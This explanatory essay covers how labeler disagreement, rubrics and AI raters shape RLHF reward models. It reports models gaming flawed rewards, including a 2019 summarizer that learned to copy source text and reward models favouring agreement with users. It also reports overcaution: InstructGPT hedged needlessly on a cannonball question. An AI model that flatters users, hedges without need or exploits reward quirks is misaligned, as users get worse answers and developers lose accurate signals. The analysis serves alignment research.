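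Two teams could show that such a gap is possible, but not how common it is. A serious version of this experiment would need about six teams, as many as the groups in Lee and colleagues' work, which allow 15 comparisons between groups. It could also include labelers who never join a call but receive a written list of every ruling their team has made, with the reasons. If they made the same choices as their colleagues on the calls, then everything that mattered could be written down. If they didn't, either the list was incomplete or people had learned something on the calls that is hard to put into words.

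## What differences in labels do to the trained model

Two labs can collect different labels and still train similar models, because many differences between labelers are random errors that cancel out. A bias that all of a team's labelers share remains, and training can amplify its effect.

### Two teams and one hedged answer

Suppose two teams judge the ibuprofen pair and thousands of pairs like it. Apart from its hedging, the hedged response is better by 0.2 on the reward model's scale because it mentions ulcers. Team A's researchers have told their labelers that hedging shows care, which adds 0.5, while team B's have told theirs that it is padding, which subtracts 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, team A prefers the hedged response sigmoid(0.2 + 0.5) = 67% of the time and team B prefers it sigmoid(0.2 − 0.5) = 43% of the time. Reward models trained on the two teams' labels will rank the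 two responses in opposite orders.

Suppose team A's labelers are also careless and reverse a random 20% of their labels. The hedged response then wins 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 33% = 60% of the time. The gap in scores shrinks from 0.7 to 0.41, but the order stays the same, as it would until half the labels were reversed. Collecting about three times as many labels from team A would make the order as certain as before, though this is expensive. More labels from team B would only make the 43% estimate more precise.

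The last step of RLHF widens the difference between the teams. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, but penalize it for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this trade-off, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to:

original probability × e^(β × r)

Here r is the response's score and β is how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the chatbot originally wrote the two responses equally often, it would write the hedged one this often after training:

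| Labels | Gap in scores | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.7 | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Team A, 20% reversed at random | 0.41 | 60% | 89% | 98% |
| Team B | −0.3 | 43% | 18% | 5% |

At β = 5, a 24-point difference between the teams' labelers becomes a 79-point difference between their chatbots. The careless labels weaken the effect on team A's chatbot, but harder training offsets most of that. Real training only approximates the formula, so the direction of the difference matters more than the exact percentages.

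### The model that learned to copy

OpenAI's 2019 project is a clear case of a model learning a behavior that labelers rewarded but researchers didn't want. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to summarize Reddit posts and another to summarize news articles, each on 60,000 human choices. The models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

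A program that copied the first three sentences of the source did even better. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time, and to the trained model's summaries 55% and 60% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but none about copying. The original model sometimes copied, those summaries were accurate, and training reinforced the habit. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model was accurate in 26 on Reddit and 29 on news. A version first trained on human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate, so labelers had a good reason to prefer the copying model.

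The researchers thought this couldn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Their second explanation is that labelers mainly checked whether text was copied, which is quick to do, instead of judging the quality the researchers had in mind.

Both explanations could be true, and the second is inferred from labelers' choices. Labelers were instructed to mark summaries down for details missing from the post. Some human-written Reddit summaries may also have contained such details, so part of the 96% could come from labelers following the instructions.

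The researchers say they failed to detect and penalize the problem, which quality control should have caught. Labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so they often noticed drops in quality only after a training run had finished. Voting wouldn't have helped, because the 96% and 84% figures already come from majorities of three labelers.

A bug in the same project showed that a consistent error can be much worse than a random one. While the researchers slept, it reversed the signs of the reward and of the penalty that normally keeps the text coherent. Labelers had followed instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. Random rewards would have taught it nothing in particular, but the reversed rewards still contained all the labelers' judgments about which text was bad.

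### What new labelers can and can't reveal

InstructGPT reports more encouraging results. The unscreened labelers preferred its model to GPT-3 about as often as the regular team did. Its reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by labelers left out of training, slightly below the roughly 73% rate at which the regular labelers agreed with one another.

These results are good evidence that the reward models hadn't merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But they can't reveal a bias shared across the project, because the left-out labelers had learned from the same researchers as the rest, and the unscreened labelers presumably had the same written instructions.

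The two invented teams show why. Team A's reward model scores the hedged response higher, so on such pairs it correctly predicts 67% of the choices made by any labeler team A's researchers trained, including labelers whose choices weren't in its training data. It predicts only 43% of team B's choices on the same pairs. Testing it on team A labelers left out of the training data would show no drop in accuracy. A test on team B might also miss the problem if the developer checked only overall accuracy. If 5% of the pairs involved hedging and the teams agreed on everything else, overall accuracy would fall by just 1.2 points.

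InstructGPT may have had a leaning of this kind. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and it listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged too much partly because they had instructed labelers to reward "epistemic humility," or openness about what one doesn't know, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a new labeler given the same instructions would tend to reward the same hedging, and her agreement with the original labelers would seem to confirm their judgments.

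### Spoiling labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of labeling mistakes by adding them deliberately. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of about 161,000 human choices after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs. One model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion.

With 10% of labels swapped at random, accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank faster. For the smaller model, it halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and for the larger one, when 33% were. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that small gaps halve at about 25%. Much like careless team A's, the reward models made fewer confident correct predictions as the share of swapped labels rose, but their confident wrong predictions did not increase.

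The effect on the trained model depended heavily on which labels were wrong. The table shows how often the smaller model, when trained on spoiled labels, reversed the order it gave when trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Share of test pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

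Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did nearly as much damage as randomizing the whole dataset. Wu treats these swaps as errors on ambiguous pairs, but reversing every label in one category is more like a leaning that labelers share than like carelessness. A ruling on borderline cases could have a similar effect, since it changes many close labels in the same direction.

Random errors also did some harm. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. When labels are a less reliable guide to quality, a reward model may rely more on an easily learned feature such as length.

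Wu then tested the effect on chatbot output. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, a spoiled reward model chose the one it scored highest, and the original reward model scored that choice. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random. The spoiled model's scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

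In other experiments, reward models tolerated a fair amount of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of labels were random and 75.7% when half were. Some random labels are right by luck, so randomizing half the labels is much milder than reversing half of them. However, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated reversals that depended on the pair, and the accuracy of standard training methods fell sharply as the share of reversed labels grew.

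Experiments on errors that labelers share seem to disagree, in large part because the models had different tasks. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting everyone's ratings along the scale did almost no harm, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), labelers who consistently rated too high or too low did more damage than labelers who rated erratically. That system had to predict the ratings themselves, so a strict labeler lowered its targets. A reward model only has to rank responses, so strictness toward both responses in a pair cancels out. Strictness toward hedging doesn't cancel out when only one of the responses hedges.

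### Training on different groups of people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of real differences between people. They recruited 1,095 participants in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained separate versions of seven language models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The training used preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

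The effects were small but consistent. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on everyone's ratings lowered it by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times as much. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The differences in one quality did not appear in the other, so a developer who tests one kind of judgment can miss a leaning in another.

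Members of each group in this comparison disagreed a lot about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. A team whose researchers have decided what counts as toxic might share a much stronger leaning than women or men do, so these results are a poor guide to the largest difference two laboratories could produce.

The study also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each response lowered it by 0.229, and taking the majority lowered it by 0.158. Using only responses on which everyone agreed lowered it by 0.039, but this version had far less data because about 85% of responses had some disagreement. The amount of data can't fully explain majority voting's weaker result, because averaging also left one rating per response. Majority voting discards information about how divided people were, which was apparently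 useful.

A modest preference in the labels can become a much stronger one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set. When only one response was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In pairs the researchers made to differ mainly in formatting, models favored the list 89.5% of the time.

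The two percentages measure different things, so they don't prove that training exaggerated the preference. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% perfectly would give the list a higher score every time, other things being equal, because it represents winning 65.5% of comparisons as a higher score. When people judged the new pairs, they mostly preferred the lists too, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs.

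Jargon is better evidence of a problem. People had chosen the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training set, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the new pairs. The training labels may not be the only cause, since a reward model starts as a language model that already has tendencies. Further training on examples that penalized the unwanted features reduced disagreement with people across five features from 39.4% to 32.5%, but developers can write such examples only for tendencies they already know about.

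### Whether large, varied data averages differences out

With enough labels from enough different people, differences between labelers may cancel out, as they do for the two invented teams. If each team supplies half the labels, the hedged response wins 55% of the time and the gap in scores is 0.19, close to the 0.2 it would be if neither team's view of hedging affected its labels. Anthropic's decision to let crowdworkers apply their own ideas of helpfulness makes sense if developers can rely on this effect.

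In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups' labels still differed substantially on these, but they ranked the six models identically. Ranking six models is an easy test, though, and the paper warns that rankings of so few models hide disagreement. If all six hedge about equally, two groups with opposite views of hedging can produce the same ranking. Reward models trained on their labels would still push a new chatbot in opposite directions on hedging.

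The result of averaging also depends on who is in the pool. If team A supplies only a quarter of the labels, the hedged response wins 49% of the time and the order reverses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors average out if they are independent and centered on the right answer, but a persistent shift in one direction remains however many labels a developer collects. They suspect that stressful work produces such shifts, but they don't yet have data to test this.

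Labelers whose errors are correlated also provide less information than the same number of independent labelers. If the correlation between any two labelers' errors is 0.05, then 1,000 labelers judging the same pair provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 20 independent ones. Errors could easily be this correlated among labelers who heard the same explanation on the same call.

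Labelers who disagree about almost everything can still share a preference. For example, a conservative and a liberal might both favor responses that agree with the user, whatever the user thinks. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can then learn to favor agreement even from data that covers both sides of every issue. Adding labelers with other political views wouldn't remove the preference for agreement.

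One experiment tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. There, picking the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common, while on the other questions it made agreement rarer. Which kind of response a reward model favors therefore predicts whether selection will increase or reduce agreement, but the experiment doesn't show that labelers caused the preference.

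How often labelers favor agreement doesn't by itself predict the direction, because strong preferences weigh more. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair and only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The average gap in scores is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09, slightly in favor of correction. A few rulings on serious cases can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in other cases, if labelers apply those rulings almost every time.

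In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues already doubted that averaging more labels would solve the practical problems of an ambiguous task. They suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best one. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst flaw may still agree that each has found a real one. A labeler who wrote "copied from the post, so it must be accurate" would also have given the researchers a reason for the choice, which they could not get from 60,000 choices alone.

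## Recording the judgment, or moving it into rubrics and AI raters

A labeler's written explanation of a judgment helps colleagues only if somebody keeps it, and helps outsiders only if somebody publishes it. Developers published a fair amount about their labelers in 2022 and 2023, but much less afterward. Over the same period, they gave more of the judging to AI raters, which also need instructions.

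### What developers publish

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation for six model families from five companies, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It looks for answers to ten questions about each family. Some concern the developer's aims, such as who chose them and which one takes priority in a conflict. Others concern the labels, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared labelers, and whether it filtered or published their work. Each answer is graded from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete).

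Only GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades, and only for their early versions. On the hiring and preparation of labelers, Chalkidis found the following:

| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Screening, demographics and full guidelines for InstructGPT | Nothing further |
| Claude | How Anthropic chose crowdworkers, with excerpts from their instructions | A general statement that outside companies manage data workers |
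| Llama | Entrance tests for Llama 2 | Nothing further |
| Gemini | General statements about diversity and good practice | Nothing further |
| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the fuller accounts have gaps. Chalkidis points out that Meta described its Llama 2 tests as being for people who wrote sample responses, so the labelers who compared responses may not have taken them.

One person read and graded all the reports, which can exceed 100 pages, and may have missed something. A blank in the table shows only that a company didn't publish its methods, and the company may still train its labelers carefully.

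Chalkidis accepts that secrecy may have contributed to the decline, but puts more weight on three other reasons: developers now write mostly about new abilities such as reasoning, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on feedback from AI models. Greater use of AI can't explain, however, why they publish so little about the human labelers they still use. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 lists choosing preferred outputs as one of data workers' tasks, and its Claude 4 documentation has a similar statement.

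Researchers left out such details before chatbots too. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined 164 papers, most of which trained programs to classify Twitter data. Of the 74 whose researchers had collected their own human labels, 63 (85%) gave no information on how labelers were trained, and 18 (24%) gave none on who they were. Geiger and colleagues counted only training with feedback or discussion, not a video or a detailed manual. They weren't very worried by the 85%, because many labeling tasks need no special training. That is reasonable for sorting tweets by topic, but less so for choosing between two answers about painkillers.

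The study's own agreement rates show why such details matter. At first, five students labeled every paper, and all five gave the same answer 67% of the time. After weekly discussions and changes to the definitions, at least two people rechecked each paper, and they agreed 85% of the time. The smaller number of people could explain the whole rise, because two people are more likely to agree than five. If each person independently gives the usual answer to a yes-or-no question 92% of the time, all five agree 0.92⁵ = 66% of the time, and two agree 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of the time. The people who rechecked the papers had also seen a summary of the first round's labels, which could have raised agreement too.

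### Ways to keep a ruling

Mercor's guide for customers, *Writing great instructions*, recommends a "clarification tracker," a spreadsheet in which labelers enter unclear cases and project leads record their decisions. It warns against leaving these decisions in Slack, where new people will struggle to find them. Mercor's own workers complained of Slack channels where nobody could answer them. The guide also recommends telling labelers how the developer will use their work, which nobody told Katya. It shows that Mercor knows about these problems, but not how often its projects follow the advice.

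In the invented calibration session, a tracker would have recorded the researcher's reasons as well as her ruling on ibuprofen. The labeler who joined after the call could then have given the 82-year-old the longer answer.

Keeping a tracker takes little time, so lack of time is a poor reason to skip it. Suppose labelers raise 30 questions a week and each takes five minutes to write up. Over a six-week contract, that is 15 hours of work, which at $100 an hour costs $1,500, or 0.3% of a $500,000 contract. The harder problem is that labelers then have 180 rulings to search, and some will conflict.

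Storing the guidelines' version number with every label helps developers trace shifts in labels and also protects labelers. Mercor warns that without the version number, a reviewer may penalize "mistakes that weren't mistakes when the data was produced."

These are the main ways to record the three kinds of missing knowledge:

| Record | What it can preserve | Main cost | Why a company might refuse |
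|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification log | Rulings that somebody stated but nobody wrote down | Somebody's time after every question | A leak would show rivals where the model is weak |
| Versioned guidelines | The same rulings, with the date each took effect | Tracking which version applied to each label | Old versions show what the company changed its mind about |
| Published documentation | Guidance that exists in writing but that outsiders haven't seen | Preparing it for outside readers | Rivals could copy the standard |
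| Recorded meetings | Spoken reasons, and some of what people can convey only by pointing at examples | Hours of video to search | Labelers may speak less freely, and a court could demand the recordings |

Datasheets are the best-known standard form proposed for documenting datasets. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that dataset users seldom consult datasheets, because the questions are open-ended and nothing in them measures quality. Their alternative, DataRubrics, covers ten aspects of a dataset, including who the annotators were, what guidelines they had and how their work was checked. It requires reasons and references to specific passages, and a language model can fill it in from a paper.

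A form like this would show whether a developer had guidelines with examples, but it would preserve the researcher's remark about disclaimers only if somebody had already written it down. The form is also hard to fill in accurately. Winata and colleagues had an expert assess each of 100 conference papers and a second expert check the result. When they rechecked 100 of the answers with help from a language model, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from confusing human annotations with a model's. If experts make mistakes like this about facts stated in a paper, developers can't expect a reviewer to catch every misapplied ruling on tone.

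### Experts write the test and a model marks it

Some developers now ask experts to write explicit criteria, in addition to, or instead of, choosing between responses. This extends an approach that works well for computer code, where a program can automatically test whether the code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature on Mercor, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write criteria to use in place of such a test.

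An expert first writes a prompt and a rubric, which is a list of what a good response should contain, usually with points for each item. An AI rater then decides which criteria a model's response meets and adds up the points, and training rewards high totals. People check some of the scores and correct the rubric. The work is often divided, with some people writing rubrics, others grading the rubrics, and others using them to write an ideal answer. People also still do some of the scoring themselves. Fortune describes Mercor contractors using detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs.

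Two experts might write the same criteria for the ibuprofen question but give them different points:

| Criterion | Hedged response A | One-line response B | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user that most adults can take both | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Names a specific risk | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| Is no longer than two sentences | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Opens with a disclaimer | Yes | No | −3 | −1 |

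The first expert's rubric gives A 4 points and B 6. The second gives A 7 and B 6. An AI rater that applied both rubrics perfectly would still reward a different response under each. The rubrics are more useful than two unexplained choices, because a researcher can see that the experts disagree mainly about the disclaimer and make a ruling. But they don't include the experts' reasons for deducting three points or one for a disclaimer.

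Much of the unwritten judgment moves to the people who produce and check rubrics. Choosing the expert is part of that judgment, since a pharmacist and an emergency doctor may worry about different risks. Rubric writers also need training. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes typing rubrics into a database in early 2026 and waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through a task with a reviewer. If the reviewer told her to deduct more points for disclaimers, the rubric would show only the new number, not the reason for it.

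Tight deadlines can also lead experts to rely on chatbots for the judgment that developers are paying them for. A retail expert in Dzieza's feature had to write requests that a model would fail at. When her time for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the tracking software and asked chatbots for help.

Someone must also decide which human labels an AI rater has to match. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) used a dataset in which three people had rated each response. All three agreed on 25.9% of the items, two agreed on 53.3%, and all three differed on 20.9%. The AI raters' scores generally tracked the human scores less closely where people disagreed more. Checking an AI rater only on unanimous items would therefore test it on the easiest quarter of the data. Majority labels cover more of the data,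 but on most of the items they cover, one of the three people had given a different rating.

### Do people agree once they have a rubric?

Detailed criteria don't guarantee that raters will agree. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people used rubrics to score students' written answers to eight tasks in medicine and economics. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but on only 5 of 31 in economics. It varied between tasks even for comparable criteria, so a developer can't assume a criterion that works for one prompt will work for another. The paper also warns against treating agreement with people as proof of quality, since an AI rater that was more accurate than the people would agree with them less.

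These raters shared a rubric. To measure how much scores depend on who writes the rubric, researchers would have to have several experts each write one for the same prompt. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) ran a similar test in which a language model wrote three separate rubrics for each coding task, and an AI rater scored the same solutions five times with each rubric.

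When the rater reused a rubric, its scores for a solution had an average standard deviation of 0.020. The average scores from different rubrics had a standard deviation of 0.081, about four times as large. Scoring each response many times and averaging the results would reduce only the smaller source of variation. The three sets of rubrics were about equally good at telling good solutions from bad ones (0.842, 0.842 and 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the correlations between their results on individual tasks were only 0.58 to 0.74. Two laboratories could therefore report equally good rubrics that reward different answers to the same prompt. Human experts might differ more than three attempts by one model did, or less if they had trained together.

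### AI raters reading the same rule

AI raters can also work from general principles instead of a rubric for each prompt. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model compares two responses against a written principle, and its choices become training data. This removes the vendor and the team lead, but a person or a model still has to interpret the principle.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI raters the complete Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of raters agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

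In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the response gave a simplified example. Claude accepted the response because it was educational and didn't claim to reveal a real bank's secrets, but o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer that the assistant wasn't a licensed financial professional. All three AI raters had the same long document, yet these two disagreed over roughly the same question that divides labelers on the ibuprofen pair.

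In another case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response left both out but stated nothing false. o3 accepted this, while Claude treated the omission as a failure of accuracy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. None of the three raters was always the strictest.

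Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' experiment probably overstates how often AI raters disagree in normal use, because the researchers designed their prompts to force a choice between two values. *SpecEval* (2025) found smaller differences. With specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, nearly all of its AI raters' average scores were within 0.05 of the mean for all raters. But raters with similar averages can still disagree about many individual responses. In the forced-choice experiment, o3 flagged 35.5% of responses and Gemini flagged 36.5%, yet they disagreed on 23% of the responses.

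A specification may also not settle which of two acceptable responses is better. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all five OpenAI models in the study refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the AI raters judged them all compliant. Both responses to the ibuprofen question might pass such a check too, but training a reward model requires a preference between them.

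Shorter rules can leave even more room for interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open models judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's list of principles for its models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

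This is less dramatic than it sounds, because one dissenting model is enough to break unanimity. If each of the five models independently departs from the usual reading 13% of the time, they fail to be unanimous in 1 − 0.87⁵ = 50% of cases. On two rules, however, they failed to be unanimous in more than 85% of conversations, compared with the 94% expected if each model had chosen by coin toss. One of these rules was that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," and it is unclear how a response such as a soup recipe could do that. Anthropic had written such principles for choosing the better of two responses, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single response, which may have made them harder to apply.

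He and colleagues then tried telling all five models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

In this formula, p is the share of models giving each answer. H is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, models without such guidance had the highest or nearly the highest average entropy. Guidance therefore helped, though some kinds worked for one rule but not another. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made judgments more consistent, but the developer still has to choose between a narrow and a broad reading, and two laboratories could choose differently.

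Courts face the same problem, but they have records of legislative debates, agency guidance and earlier decisions to guide them. He et al. point out that writing rules for constitutional AI leaves no comparable record. A clarification log could provide one for both human and AI raters.

### What Skywork's comparison measures

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI, 2025) compared human and AI judgment by their effect on a reward model. The team started with public preference data and tried different ways of choosing which pairs to keep. Human curation raised the reward model's score by 2.3 points, while filtering additional pairs with AI models alone raised it by 0.1, which could easily be chance.

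A second experiment varied what the human labelers had to work with:

| What labelers had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Starting point, before the new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Written notes on each pair as well | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

A language model had drafted the notes, which described the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what users would want, and how to judge that particular pair. Under the full protocol, labelers had to look up facts with a search engine and check code by having a language model run it. They could consult AI models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

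These scores are averages over benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the response already marked as better. They don't measure how often labelers agreed or whether labelers applied a given standard. Several of the benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, so much of the gain from the full protocol may have come from catching wrong answers. A search engine can help a labeler check whether ibuprofen and paracetamol interact, but not decide how much caution a chatbot should show.

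The smaller differences are also uncertain because labelers judged a different set of pairs in each condition. When the researchers trained reward models on the three sets beforehand, the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labeling is within that range, and the further 0.7-point gain from the notes is barely outside it. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much more convincing.

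The comparison therefore supports human labeling with good tools, rather than human labeling in general. The researchers suggest that weak AI raters may explain the 0.1. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models at the end of 2026 might do much better.

### The case for writing it down

People who believe enough effort could put the judgment into words can point to how much of it turned out to be easy to state. The Moscow physicist's advice about the thread would have fit in one sentence of a paper. Lee and colleagues' pairs of researchers could explain on their calls whether they were judging a reply in context. Few abilities seem harder to put into words than humor, but one recent job advertisement in Dzieza's feature sought an expert in the humor of North American teenagers who could explain it in clear, logical language.

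Rubrics make the judgment easier to record because each can be written for a single prompt. A general guideline on hedging has to cover subjects as different as alcohol, antidepressants and borrowed ladders, while a rubric for a question about ibuprofen and paracetamol only has to cover those two drugs.

Most teams could also still improve their written guidelines. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines from major language-technology conferences, which found that 77% had at least one fault, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case. Low agreement under guidelines like these doesn't show that better ones would fail. Developers can find unclear passages cheaply by having several AI raters apply a draft and checking where they disagree, as Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suggest.

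The medical and economics rubrics are the best evidence against this view. They split the judgment into more than 100 separate criteria, but people reached acceptable agreement on only about a third. Some criteria may have been badly written, but each added criterion also gives people more to interpret.

### The case for practice

On this view, labelers can learn some kinds of judgment only from examples. A labeler who has seen a researcher's choices on 200 pairs may predict the next one correctly without being able to state a rule. OpenAI relied on this in 2020, when it told labelers that they would learn through practice and feedback how to trade one quality against another. Even people whose job is to write criteria may need practice and feedback, as Fowler's wait for a reviewer suggests.

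Skywork's project offers some indirect support. Before its AI raters judged a pair, the researchers showed them similar pairs that people had already labeled. This improved the reward model by 0.9 points over AI labeling without the examples. The examples evidently added something that the written instructions lacked, though on these benchmarks they may have helped more with facts than with taste.

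That result also weakens the claim that people have to learn the judgment from one another in person. Even if nobody can put the judgment into words, a developer can store the researcher's 200 choices and show them to next year's labelers. Labelers would still sometimes need the researcher herself. For example, if none of the stored pairs involves a child, they can't show her view on warnings for a nine-year-old. The proposed experiment with two research teams could measure how much access to the researcher matters if it included labelers who see only the stored choices.

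### The case for leaving it to AI raters

If AI raters do most of the judging, it may not matter much that a few thousand contractors learn by word of mouth. Chalkidis reports that most of Llama 3's training data was already model-generated in 2024. An AI rater's prompt is a complete record of the developer's instructions, so rulings aren't forgotten or garbled as they are passed to newcomers. If the researchers change their minds about disclaimers, they can edit one line and relabel a million pairs, which would be far too expensive with human labelers. For mathematics and code, automatic checks can often replace the judgment altogether.

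This is a good argument about the losses between researcher and labeler, since a developer with one AI rater doesn't need pods, weekly calls or a project lead who shortens three sentences to one. But the labels also depend on the rater's training, which the prompt doesn't record. Claude and o3 read the same specification and disagreed about disclaimers because their training differed, and for most models that training includes earlier human judgments. He and colleagues infer that using a different model as the judge could produce a significantly different chatbot from the same rules.

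A single AI rater also applies one interpretation to everything it rates. If ten labelers disagree about hedging, their labels show that the question is open, whereas an AI rater asked ten times may give the same answer each time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar risk in law, where judges have begun to ask language models for the ordinary meaning of a disputed word. This assumes that there is one correct answer, and using a more capable model doesn't help if there isn't.

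Developers replace their models often, and a new AI rater may apply the same prompt differently. After a switch, a developer's chatbot could start adding disclaimers again. To catch this, the developer needs a set of pairs that its researchers have already judged, including some like the ibuprofen pair. The researchers still have to agree on those judgments, and someone has to write down the reasons.
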